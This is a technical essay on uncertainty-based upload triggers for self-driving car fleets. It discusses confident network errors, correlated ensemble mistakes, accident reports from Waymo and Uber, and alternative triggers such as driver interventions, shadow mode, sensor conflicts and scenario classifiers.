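An uncertainty score is least useful when the network has seen few examples, which is also when labels are most valuable. In Nguyen and colleagues' satellite study, an extreme case, the network began with 12 labelled image patches, and the satellite could send only six more to the ground for labelling in each round. Choosing patches by their BALD uncertainty score worked no better than choosing them at random for estimating cloud cover, and random choice reduced the error faster for land cover.

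Nguyen and colleagues got better results by using both the most and the least uncertain patches. People label the six most uncertain patches, and the satellite's own networks label the ones they are most certain about. The method allows no more automatic labels than human ones, so that early mistakes do not outnumber the correct labels. An earlier method that automatically labelled all the remaining patches improved quickly and then stalled.

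Much of the improvement seems to come from the automatic labels. When the group chose the patches at random but kept the rest of the method, the land-cover results did not differ significantly from those obtained by choosing by uncertainty at any of four checkpoints. For clouds, choosing by uncertainty was significantly better at five of eight checkpoints.

The usual remedy is to start with a larger random sample, but this does not always work. Karamcheti and colleagues increased the random starting set from a tenth of the pool to half. The selection methods improved relative to random choice but still did not beat it, because the unlearnable questions were still in the pool. Starting from a network trained on other images may help more. Frickenstein and colleagues started with only about 60 random street scenes, but their networks had already learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs.

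A deployed fleet already has a trained network, so this problem arises mainly when developers add a new class or the fleet enters a country with unfamiliar signs. In those cases, random uploads or hand-picked images are probably the better choice for the first rounds.

### Class frequencies that no longer match the road

Images that the network is uncertain about contain more of some classes than ordinary driving does. This is often an advantage, and it helps explain why training on NVIDIA's 300,000 chosen images gave better results than training on the entire pool. Average precision for bicycles was 62.0 with the chosen images and 55.6 with the entire pool, and for pedestrians it was 72.5 and 69.2. For cars, which the network already detected well, it was slightly lower with the chosen images, at 91.9 compared with 92.3.

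The disadvantage is that the network learns the wrong frequencies. Bui and colleagues compare this to predicting a presidential election from the most informative voters and ending up with a sample dominated by New York. If bicycles make up 10% of the objects in the training set but 1% on the road, the network will report too many of them. Developers can correct its probabilities with the ratio of the two frequencies:

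corrected *p*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ × (frequency of class *k* on the road / frequency of class *k* in training)

If the network gives an object a 50% probability of being a bicycle, the correction gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "bicycle" and 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 for "something else", so the corrected probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.55), or about 8%. The correction assumes that the bicycles in the training set look like those on the road. An uncertainty trigger violates this assumption because it mainly collects bicycles that are dark, distant or half hidden.

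Mixing in ordinary data avoids relying on that assumption, and the successful studies all did so in some form. NVIDIA's engineers added about 17,000 chosen night images to 850,000 others, and two thirds of Marvi and colleagues' training scenes were random. None of these studies measured which proportion works best. In the closest test, NVIDIA's engineers selected half of the images from the top of the uncertainty ranking and half from the bottom. This scored 74.0, compared with 75.3 when all the images came from the top, but images from the bottom of the ranking are less useful than random ones.

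The proportion also changes over time. If a fleet uploads 10,000 uncertain images a day, after 85 days the uploads equal an original training set of 850,000 images. If the operator keeps a fixed share of the upload budget for random images, the ordinary part of the training set grows too, and the random images also provide the road frequencies needed for the correction.

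## Errors the network makes with confidence

An uncertainty trigger can keep improving a network without ever uploading its most dangerous errors. Premise 4 excludes this by assuming that serious errors raise the uncertainty score. Operators cannot test the premise from their uploads, which contain only the errors that did raise the score. The evidence comes from accident reports and from experiments in which researchers knew the right answers.

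### Unknown unknowns

Researchers often call confident errors "unknown unknowns". *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) uses this term, and calls cases in which a model is uncertain "known unknowns". It warns that labelling the least certain cases, as most active learning does, makes unknown unknowns harder to find.

One study examined two programs that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Checking random pages is a slow way to find such a program's errors. In the study's example, one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the program classifies 95% of pages correctly. A person would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hate-speech page that the program had passed as harmless.

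Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid people to search the web for pages that would fool the programs. They paid up to 50 cents per page, and the payment rose with the program's confidence in its wrong answer. For comparison, students checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence level.

| | Adult content | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the pages people submitted | More than 25% | 27% |
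| Errors among the sampled pages | 16% | 9% |

The program was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that people submitted. That share may not hold for all errors, because people earned more for finding confident ones. Most errors in the sample were close to the boundary between the two classes.

Attenberg and colleagues also trained new classifiers on each set of pages. A classifier trained on the submitted pages did well on other submitted pages but poorly on the sampled ones, and vice versa. The confident errors therefore had something in common, and learning from the less certain cases did little to correct them.

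In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) deliberately created unknown unknowns by training a model on photographs in which every dog was black and no cat was. The model could separate the animals by colour alone, so it would confidently label a white dog as a cat.

The researchers next searched for errors among the photographs that the model had labelled "cat" with more than 65% confidence, and could check only a fifth of them. Checking the lowest-confidence photographs first, as an uncertainty trigger would, did worse than their method, which groups similar photographs, checks a few from each group and then concentrates on the groups that contain errors. Most of its checks soon went to white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few to white cats.

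If a model uses only colour, it gives a white dog and a white cat the same confidence, so no confidence threshold can separate them. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced this bias themselves, so their experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Their 65% confidence threshold also includes many predictions that an operator would not call confident.

The road-safety standard ISO 21448 uses "unknown" in a different sense. It covers hazards that arise although nothing in the car has broken, for example because the software misinterprets a scene. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. "Unknown" therefore describes what people know, not how confident the network is. For hazardous scenarios that the network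 gets wrong, the two meanings combine as follows:

| | Network is uncertain | Network is confident |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the scenario | The trigger can collect more examples | Developers can search for examples or write a rule |
| Developers do not know the scenario | The trigger can discover it | Neither the trigger nor the developers are looking for it |

An uncertainty trigger is most valuable when it catches a scenario that nobody had thought of, but it can do this only if the network is uncertain about that scenario.

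### Learned shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature, such as a dog's colour, that gives the right answer in the training data but not in general. If the shortcut always works in training, nothing pushes the network to learn anything else. Training also rewards confidence in correct answers, so the network becomes confident in the answers it bases on the shortcut.

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a network may learn to recognise the ground and call a cow on a beach a camel. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) notes that tools for explaining a network's answers often fail to reveal such shortcuts unless developers already suspect them.

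Porsche's *Identifying corner cases* (2025) describes a truck on a motorway carrying a car that faces backwards. The camera system of a car behind the truck interprets the load as an oncoming vehicle, and the emergency braking system prepares to intervene. In another case, a driver assistance system mistook the edge of some snow for a lane boundary and moved the car sideways.

Porsche does not say how confident the systems were or why they made these errors. A shortcut could explain the truck example, since in ordinary driving almost every moving car whose front faces the camera is coming towards it. If the image is sharp and the network correctly identifies the front of a car, the uncertainty score may not rise. Porsche searches for such cases with a separate network that looks for unusual recordings.

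### High confidence far from the training data

Some confident errors result from the way common networks are built. Most image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost completely confident if an input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

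1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region the same units are active, so the logit of each class *k* follows a simple linear formula, *f*ₖ(**x**) = **v**ₖ · **x** + *a*ₖ.
2. Take an input **x** and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one.
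3. In this last region, the logit of class *k* is α(**v**ₖ · **x**) + *a*ₖ. The class with the largest **v**ₖ · **x** moves ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax confidence in this class is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As the leads grow, the confidence approaches 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same **v**ₖ in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. Setting *T* = 2 halves the leads, so the network reaches the same confidence at roughly twice the distance.

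The theorem does not directly apply to camera images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, so α cannot grow without limit. To test images within that limit, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of these images.

A car will rarely see random noise, so the tests with real photographs are more relevant. A network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 95% confidence on familiar test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. This drop is too small for a good upload trigger. A threshold that uploads 5% of the familiar images would upload only 22% of the house numbers.

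Hein and colleagues partly remedied this by training the network to be uncertain about noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. With the same 5% threshold, the trigger would then upload 88% of the house numbers. The training did not help with photographs of classrooms, of which the trigger would upload 33% before the training and 32% after. They note that confidence is harder to reduce when the new images are structured more like the training images. Unfamiliar road scenes usually resemble familiar ones closely.

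The problem is not inevitable for every kind of classifier. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, which add up terms that shrink with the distance to each training example:

*f*ₖ(**x**) = Σ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖**x** − **x**ₗ‖²), where the sum runs over the training examples **x**ₗ

Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so all classes get nearly the same probability.

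An ensemble might still detect some of these errors, even though the theorem about ReLU networks applies to each member. Each member becomes confident far from the training data, but the members may be confident in different classes, and their disagreement would then raise the uncertainty score.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Disagreement reveals an error only if the members do not all make it. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure of how often networks err on the same images:

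κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Suppose two networks are each right 90% of the time. By chance they would both be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so *c*_exp is 0.82. If they are actually both right on 86% and both wrong on 6%, *c*_obs is 0.92 and κ is 0.56. A κ of 1 would mean that they err on exactly the same images.

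The study compared errors made by people and by 16 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks' errors matched each other more closely than people's did, even across different architectures. The study concludes that ensembles of such networks may be less effective than hoped.

Training data seems to affect which errors a network makes more than architecture does. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), two different architectures trained on the same images made more similar errors than two copies of one architecture trained on very different images. This suggests that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts.

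All members of an ensemble usually learn from the same recordings, which is a problem for a fleet. If the recordings never show a car facing backwards on a truck, no member is trained on one. Training each member on a random part of the recordings doesn't help, because the example is missing from every part.

Shared errors also limit what an operator gains from adding networks to an ensemble. If five networks are each wrong on 1% of images, independently of one another, all five are wrong on one image in 10 billion. But if every network relies on the same shortcut, and that shortcut gives the wrong answer on one image in 1,000, they are all wrong at least that often, however many networks the operator adds.

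*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a bumper beam deforms in a crash. Nine of them had nearly the same average error, about 2.5%. A range of two standard deviations around the ensemble's prediction should contain the true value about 95% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. At one point on the beam, in one test, the networks agreed closely with each other but shared a bias, and the range contained the true value only 5% of the time.

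### Labels that are consistently wrong

Random labelling errors make a network less certain, while consistent ones can make it confident in the wrong answer. Suppose labellers label a random 10% of distant red lights as amber. The network learns to give such lights probabilities of about 90% red and 10% amber, an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the labelling instructions say that anyone with a bicycle is a cyclist, the network learns to call a person pushing a bicycle a cyclist, with an entropy close to zero.

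A network can learn an error from its labelling instructions, for example if they lead labellers to mislabel people pushing bicycles. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the error if the same labellers prepared the test images, because the network's wrong answer matches the wrong label. Uploading more images of people pushing bicycles wouldn't correct it, since the labellers would follow the same instructions.

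It is unclear how much this affects driving data. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) cites an estimate that about 6% of the ImageNet validation images have label errors, but that figure includes random errors. *LFA*, which trained a monitor to predict missed objects, gives two examples from the KITTI driving dataset. The monitor raised what looked like false alarms on images where annotators had left out distant vehicles and a bicycle. The detector had still found these objects. But if annotators regularly left out distant vehicles, a detector trained on their labels would learn to treat those vehicles as background.

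### Objects that get no score

A detector scores only the objects it reports, so a missed object may be its most confident error. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) measured how often a traffic-sign detector misses signs when it discards boxes below 50% confidence. It missed 25% of the signs in normal Belgian test images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog.

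Lowering the confidence threshold would recover some of the signs. But to miss as few signs in rain or fog as in normal weather, the detector would have to accept every box it proposed.

Rahman and colleagues then compared three ways to find the missed signs:

- A classifier examined the discarded boxes, and low uncertainty under Monte Carlo dropout indicated a sign.
- A classifier learned from examples which discarded boxes contained signs.
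- A separate network examined the detector's internal features for areas that had responded strongly but had not led to a detection.

The table gives the share of alarms that were real misses when each method found 80% of the missed signs.

| Method | Normal | Simulated rain | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Classifier for discarded boxes | 49% | 41% | 26% |
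| Network that uses internal features | 90% | 89% | 77% |

The detector's features often contained evidence of signs that it failed to report. But the network that used these features had to learn from labelled misses, so it was not simply measuring uncertainty. The dropout method also performed worse in rain and fog, when the detector missed the most signs.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports a less favourable result for a LiDAR detector. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, which happened in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. A score that rose as the detector's highest confidence in a frame fell had an AUROC of 0.436, slightly worse than chance at identifying these errors.

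Yatbaz and colleagues think this happens because frames with missed objects usually contain more objects, so the detector is more likely to be very confident about at least one. A trigger that used this score would select frames with few objects over crowded ones where the detector had missed someone. The result applies to this simple score, and a score that combined all the detections might do better.

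### Errors that are small in the score and large on the road

The usual uncertainty scores do not include the consequences of an error, as the earlier example of the van and the pedestrian showed. Those consequences also depend on how long the error lasts and where it happens. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped one. A single missed image is harmless because the car's tracker keeps track of an object until the detector has missed it in nine images in a row. Five more misses, making 14 in a row, lead to a crash. The paper does not count a missed car as hazardous if it is outside the area in front of the vehicle.

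A trigger based on flicker would upload the harmless single miss but not the hazardous case in which the detector never finds the stopped car.

An operator can weight the uncertainty score by the expected damage, but the damage estimate may also be wrong. In May 2024 a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions under which this could happen, including that the perception system had given the pole a low damage score and that the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. A trigger that multiplied uncertainty by this damage score would have given the pole a low priority.

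Sometimes the car perceives a hazard correctly but responds badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit in April 2026. The car identified the water as potentially impassable but only slowed down and drove on. Even a perfect uncertainty score for the detector could have been low here, because the detection was correct.

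### Two accidents and what they say about uncertainty

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The pickup was partly in the car's lane. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

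Waymo (2024) found that its software had predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo has not published the uncertainty of the predictions that preceded the collisions, so the software may have been confident in them, or it may have been uncertain and kept driving.

The case shows how quickly a fleet can repeat an error. The recall covered 444 vehicles with the same software, and Waymo began installing a correction nine days after the collisions. Even if a trigger had uploaded the first encounter, Waymo could not have retrained the network before the second.

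The same thing happened in 2026 with motorway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's possible explanations for the May events are that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or that it failed to recognise the construction zone. Cars that run the same software are like ensemble members with identical weights, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

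The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is different because the software's doubt was visible. A test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
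|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and unknown object | Changes between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

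The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict that she was crossing the road. When it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced over concerns about false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

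The NTSB does not report numerical uncertainty scores, but the classification kept changing, so a trigger that counted label changes would very probably have selected this recording. Premise 4 therefore holds for at least one fatal error.

It is less clear that such a trigger could have prevented the crash. The trigger would have had to upload similar but harmless encounters beforehand, and the NTSB does not say how often labels changed in ordinary driving. Better labels would also have addressed only part of the problem, because engineers had designed the software to discard the earlier positions. Uber changed this after the crash.

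### How steady progress can hide the remaining errors

The loop of uploading and retraining makes confident errors a larger share of all errors over time. Suppose a fleet's network initially makes two types of error, each 1,000 times per round. Misreading traffic lights in fog raises the uncertainty score, but misjudging towed vehicles almost never does. The trigger uploads examples of the foggy lights, and each round of retraining halves the errors on them.

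| Rounds of retraining | Errors on foggy lights | Errors on towed vehicles | Towed vehicles as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 2 | 250 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 | 89% |
| 4 | 63 | 1,000 | 94% |
| 5 | 31 | 1,000 | 97% |

An operator who counts errors among the uploads sees them fall from 1,000 to 31, but the true total has fallen only from 2,000 to 1,031. If the errors on towed vehicles are more dangerous than the others, the risk has fallen by less than half.

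Meanwhile, the share of all errors that the trigger uploads has fallen from half at the start to about 3% after five rounds. A car with a fixed upload budget could lower its uncertainty threshold as the foggy lights become easier, but this helps only if towed vehicles score higher than ordinary traffic. Otherwise the car fills its budget with images that the network already handles correctly.

The example assumes that learning about foggy lights does not affect how the network handles towed vehicles. The new images might help with both, for example if some happen to show a tow truck. But Attenberg and colleagues' classifiers learned little about confident errors from less certain cases, so the assumption is plausible. Errors on towed vehicles could even increase if a program that also misjudges them labels the uploads, because it would add wrong labels to the training set whenever a towed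 vehicle appeared in a foggy scene.

### Whether better scores and broader training will help

Defenders of uncertainty triggers can reply that these failures come from weak scores and narrow training data. A network pretrained on a very large and varied collection of images has probably seen white dogs and cows on beaches. Newer scores also use more of the network's internal state than softmax scores do. If the scores and the training data both keep improving, the network should make fewer serious errors with confidence.

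Recent work gives this reply some support. *LFA* compared monitors trained to recognise images in which a detector had missed objects, using two detectors and two driving datasets. A monitor that used only the detector's confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85, and one that used internal features from several layers had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91. At the thresholds tested, the monitor with internal features still failed to flag 3% to 21% of the images with missed objects.

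The gains were smaller for Yatbaz and colleagues' LiDAR detector. Their best monitor used internal features from four successive frames and had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 with one frame. To catch half of the frames with a missed road user, it would have to flag about 28% of all frames, far more than most fleets could upload. Both monitors were also trained on labelled misses, so they may not detect unlabelled types of miss.

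*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that runs a common-sense reasoning program whenever the detector's uncertainty passes a threshold. This greatly reduced the number of missed detections. In the traffic-light test, however, the uncertainty came from noise added to the detector, so the improvement does not show that the system would catch confident errors.

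The effect of broader pretraining is easier to study in language models, which learn from very large collections of text. *Wrong Together* (2026) used several models to simulate people's answers to questions in different countries. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, but their disagreement predicted well which estimated differences were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.16 lower for absolute values.

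A likely reason is that much of the shared error was the same in every country. If all models overestimate an answer by 10 points everywhere, the error cancels when they compare two countries but remains in the estimate for each one. A car has to judge the scene in front of it, which is more like estimating the answer for one country than comparing two.

Models' mistakes may become more alike as the models become more capable. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence of this. It also reviews a study of 71 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance.

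Shared errors can be rare. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) asked four models from different families 198 difficult science questions and 530 mathematics questions. All four agreed on a wrong answer to six of the science questions and none of the mathematics questions. The paper counts four of those six, about 2% of the science questions, as genuine shared errors. In one physics problem, all four models made the same assumption and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536, so no measure of disagreement could have flagged the answer.

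Larger networks may also disagree less for a reason unrelated to how much they have learned. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) argues that a large network can behave like the average of many smaller ones. If small networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averages of 100 independent predictions have a standard deviation of only 1 point. Large networks that behave like these averages would therefore agree closely even on inputs where the small ones differ. The paper demonstrates the effect with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and disagreed less with one another as they grew. This may help explain why the epistemic share fell for larger networks in Christensen and colleagues' experiments.

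Broader training can reduce the number of confident errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect through disagreement. If an operator installs a larger network and sees fewer uncertain images, the operator cannot tell from the scores alone whether the network makes fewer errors or has become more confident in them. To find out, the operator has to label some images that the cars selected without using the score.

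## Triggers that do not rely on the network's own uncertainty

When a network is confidently wrong, outside evidence may still contradict it. The driver may brake, a cyclist may turn left after the network predicted a right turn, or the radar may detect an object where the camera network detects none. A trigger can use these contradictions without an uncertainty score. Other triggers detect situations that engineers have listed in advance, or select images at random.

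### Interventions and hard braking

If a driver assistance system is steering and the driver takes over, the system may have made an error. The car can save the seconds before and after the takeover, regardless of how confident the network was. The recording also shows what the driver did instead, which is often part of the answer the network should have given.

Tesla also uses interventions to test new software. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of the company's AI team, describes a driver who intervened at night because the car came close to a pedestrian walking a dog. When the team replayed the recording with newer software, the car left more room.

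Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to errors, such as choosing a different exit, and hard braking is often the right response to someone else's mistake. Still, both events are easy to detect, and Volkswagen uses similar events as triggers in its customers' cars.

The more serious problem is that intervention triggers can miss errors the driver doesn't react to. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking down before the crash, so a trigger based on driver intervention would have fired too late or not at all. Drivers also can't react to errors they can't see. If the network misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the car drives past as it should and nobody intervenes, but the next pedestrian it misses may step into the road. A hard-braking trigger similarly misses cases where the car should have braked but didn't.

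### What replaces the driver in a driverless car

Waymo's driverless taxis have no driver to intervene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the Critic, a set of networks that instead examine driving recordings and flag poor behaviour. Waymo generates a better alternative for each flagged event and trains the driving network on it. It then runs the new version in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.

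Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic checks millions of road miles a week for unsafe or illegal driving and for uncomfortable driving, such as rough braking. Riders and local communities also report problems. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its driving system risks "grading its own homework".

The Critic reduces this risk but probably doesn't remove it. Waymo builds the driving network, the simulator and the Critic from the same large model, so they may share some errors, as the members of an ensemble often do. The Critic has the advantage of examining recordings afterwards, when the outcome is available. If the car cut off a cyclist, the Critic can flag this even if the driving network was confident in its plan. But if both networks mistake a closed lane for an open one, the Critic may not flag the car for driving into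 it. Neither article gives the share of errors that the Critic misses.

Waymo's cars can also request advice from a remote employee. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these employees are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. They respond only when a car sends a request and don't monitor the cars continuously. A trigger that saved every request would work much like an uncertainty trigger, because a confident error would not prompt a request.

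Requests can also come in bursts. Waymo said in a filing with the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, that during a blackout on 20 December 2025 its cars sent far more requests than usual for confirmation at dark traffic lights, and replies slowed down. A fleet that uploaded a recording with every request would have collected many recordings of dark traffic lights that day.

### The school buses in Austin

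Outsiders can find errors that matter, as a series of incidents with school buses shows. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on, and that the company attributed this to a software problem.

The federal investigation into Waymo cars passing school buses began with a media report about a car in Atlanta, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The school district in Austin then reported 19 more incidents, five of which happened after Waymo wrote to the district about software updates. By late January 2026 the district had documented 23. Cameras on the buses recorded them, and the violations continued after Waymo's December recall, Education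 Week (2026) reports. These sources don't show whether the Critic flagged the problem before the schools did.

In one of the incidents, the car was uncertain, so an uncertainty trigger could have selected the recording. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus had active signals. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. If Waymo had used the employee's answer as the label, it would have added an error to the training data.

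Comparing the car with human drivers would not have helped much either, because five other vehicles also passed the bus. The cameras on the bus could expose the error because they recorded the bus's signals independently of what the Waymo car or the other drivers perceived.

### Shadow mode and checks against later events

In shadow mode, a simple trigger measures the largest distance between the driver's path and the one the network proposed over the next few seconds:

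*d* = max over *t* of ‖**x**_driver(*t*) − **x**_network(*t*)‖

For example, the car saves the recording if *d* exceeds 2 metres. Unlike an intervention trigger, this trigger also works while the assistance system is switched off, so a fleet can learn from all its driving.

Rivian, a US maker of electric cars, uses a trigger for differences between the driver's path and the predicted one, according to Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*, a machine transcript of the company's presentation. Rivian can also run a new version of its software in the background of the current one, which it calls apprentice mode. It compares the new version with both the human drivers and the current version over tens of millions of miles.

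The driver's path isn't always the right answer. Two good drivers may change lanes at different moments, which makes *d* large even though neither path is wrong. Drivers also share bad habits. In Rivian's example, the most human-like way to approach a stop sign is to slow almost to a stop and then roll past it, and much of the company's data looks like that. A network that had learned to do the same would produce a path close to the driver's, so the trigger would not fire. In training, Rivian therefore also ranks possible paths by how well they follow the rules of the road.

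A car can also check a prediction against what happened next. Suppose the network predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds. Three seconds later, the car measures the cyclist's position **y** and compares it with the predicted position **ŷ**:

*e* = ‖**ŷ** − **y**‖

A car can also save a recording when a road user's later position differs from the one the network predicted. If a cyclist ends up 6 metres from the predicted position, the prediction was wrong, however confident the network was. The car only needs enough memory to keep the recording until the outcome is clear, and doesn't need a label or an attentive driver. This trigger would probably have saved recordings of the encounters with the towed pickup truck in Phoenix, whose movement Waymo's software predicted incorrectly.

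Later images can also reveal objects that the detector found too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and detects a pedestrian standing 15 metres ahead. Three seconds earlier, the pedestrian was 60 metres ahead. If nothing blocked the view and the detector reported nobody, it missed the pedestrian, and the car can save the earlier images. This check fails if the detector never finds the pedestrian, because the car has no later detection to compare with the earlier images.

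A large difference can arise without any error, as when a cyclist swerves around a pothole that the cameras could not see. Fast driving also produces large differences, as it did in Marvi and colleagues' tests. Setting a separate threshold for each range of speeds would stop motorway driving from filling the upload budget.

### Disagreement with other sensors or a larger model

A second sensor can reveal an object that the camera network missed. If the radar tracks something in the car's lane for half a second and the camera network reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. Tesla used triggers for conflicts between camera and radar, and between different cameras, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), an article about a talk by Andrej Karpathy.

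By the time of that talk, Tesla had started building cars without radar. Karpathy said the camera network had become so much better than the radar that the radar mostly added noise. A sensor that is worse on average can still expose some of the better sensor's errors, even if its noise may be a good reason not to steer by it. Cars without radar can't check the camera network's output against radar in this way.

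Sensors also differ in which errors they can reveal. According to Waymo, LiDAR measures precise shapes, radar tracks speeds through rain and fog, and cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. LiDAR and radar therefore can't reveal that a network has mistaken a red light for a green one. A detailed map can't show the light's current colour either, but it can reveal that the network missed the light altogether.

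A trigger for sensor conflicts requires a separate answer from each sensor. Rivian combines its camera, radar and LiDAR data early in a single network, which produces one joint answer. This may improve driving, but engineers who want such a trigger have to add outputs that each use only one sensor.

Elluswamy explains that Tesla's cars have two chips that each run a copy of the driving network and check each other. This protects against a chip failing, but it doesn't help find the network's mistakes, because two copies with the same weights and the same images make the same mistakes.

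A larger network on a server may recognise what the onboard network gets wrong, particularly if it can use later images. Rivian already uses large offline models to label most of its training data. Whenever such a model labels an upload, engineers can compare its answer to the onboard network's with almost no extra work. However, the server can only check images it has received. The car could send a small image every 10 seconds and upload the full recording only if the server finds a disagreement. At 100 kilobytes per image, this takes 36 megabytes per hour of driving, but it misses anything that happens between two images.

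Computing power limits this check too. Waymo's largest models are too big to evaluate hundreds of millions of miles even in the cloud, so the company trains smaller versions to imitate them. A larger model may also share the onboard network's errors, especially if engineers trained one to imitate the other.

### Small classifiers for named scenarios

If engineers already know what the network gets wrong, they can search for it directly. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a European patent that Tesla first filed for in 2018, describes how a fleet can do this. Suppose the network handles tunnel exits badly. Engineers then:

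- collect a few hundred images, some with tunnel exits and some without
- run them through a copy of the car's network and record the output of one of its intermediate layers
- train a small classifier to recognise tunnel exits from this output
- send the classifier to the cars over the air, together with a threshold and other conditions.

The classifier can be as simple as one list of weights **w** and a constant *b*. If **f** is the output of the intermediate layer, the score is

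*s* = **w** · **f** + *b*

In the patent's example, *s* runs from −1 to 1, and the car saves the image if *s* is above 0.5. With 1,024 numbers in **f**, each score takes about 1,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the network. A car might store up to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time. The classifiers don't affect how the car drives, so Tesla can send out a new one without updating the driving software. Karpathy suggests that a classifier for cobblestones could start returning images within minutes.

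The score *s* measures how much an image resembles the chosen scenario, not how uncertain the network is. The trigger can therefore select an image of a tunnel exit that the network misreads with complete confidence. Reading an intermediate layer helps because the network's final output leaves out much of the information in the image. However, a scenario may differ from ordinary driving only in details that the chosen layer has discarded. Engineers can train classifiers on several layers and keep the one that works best.

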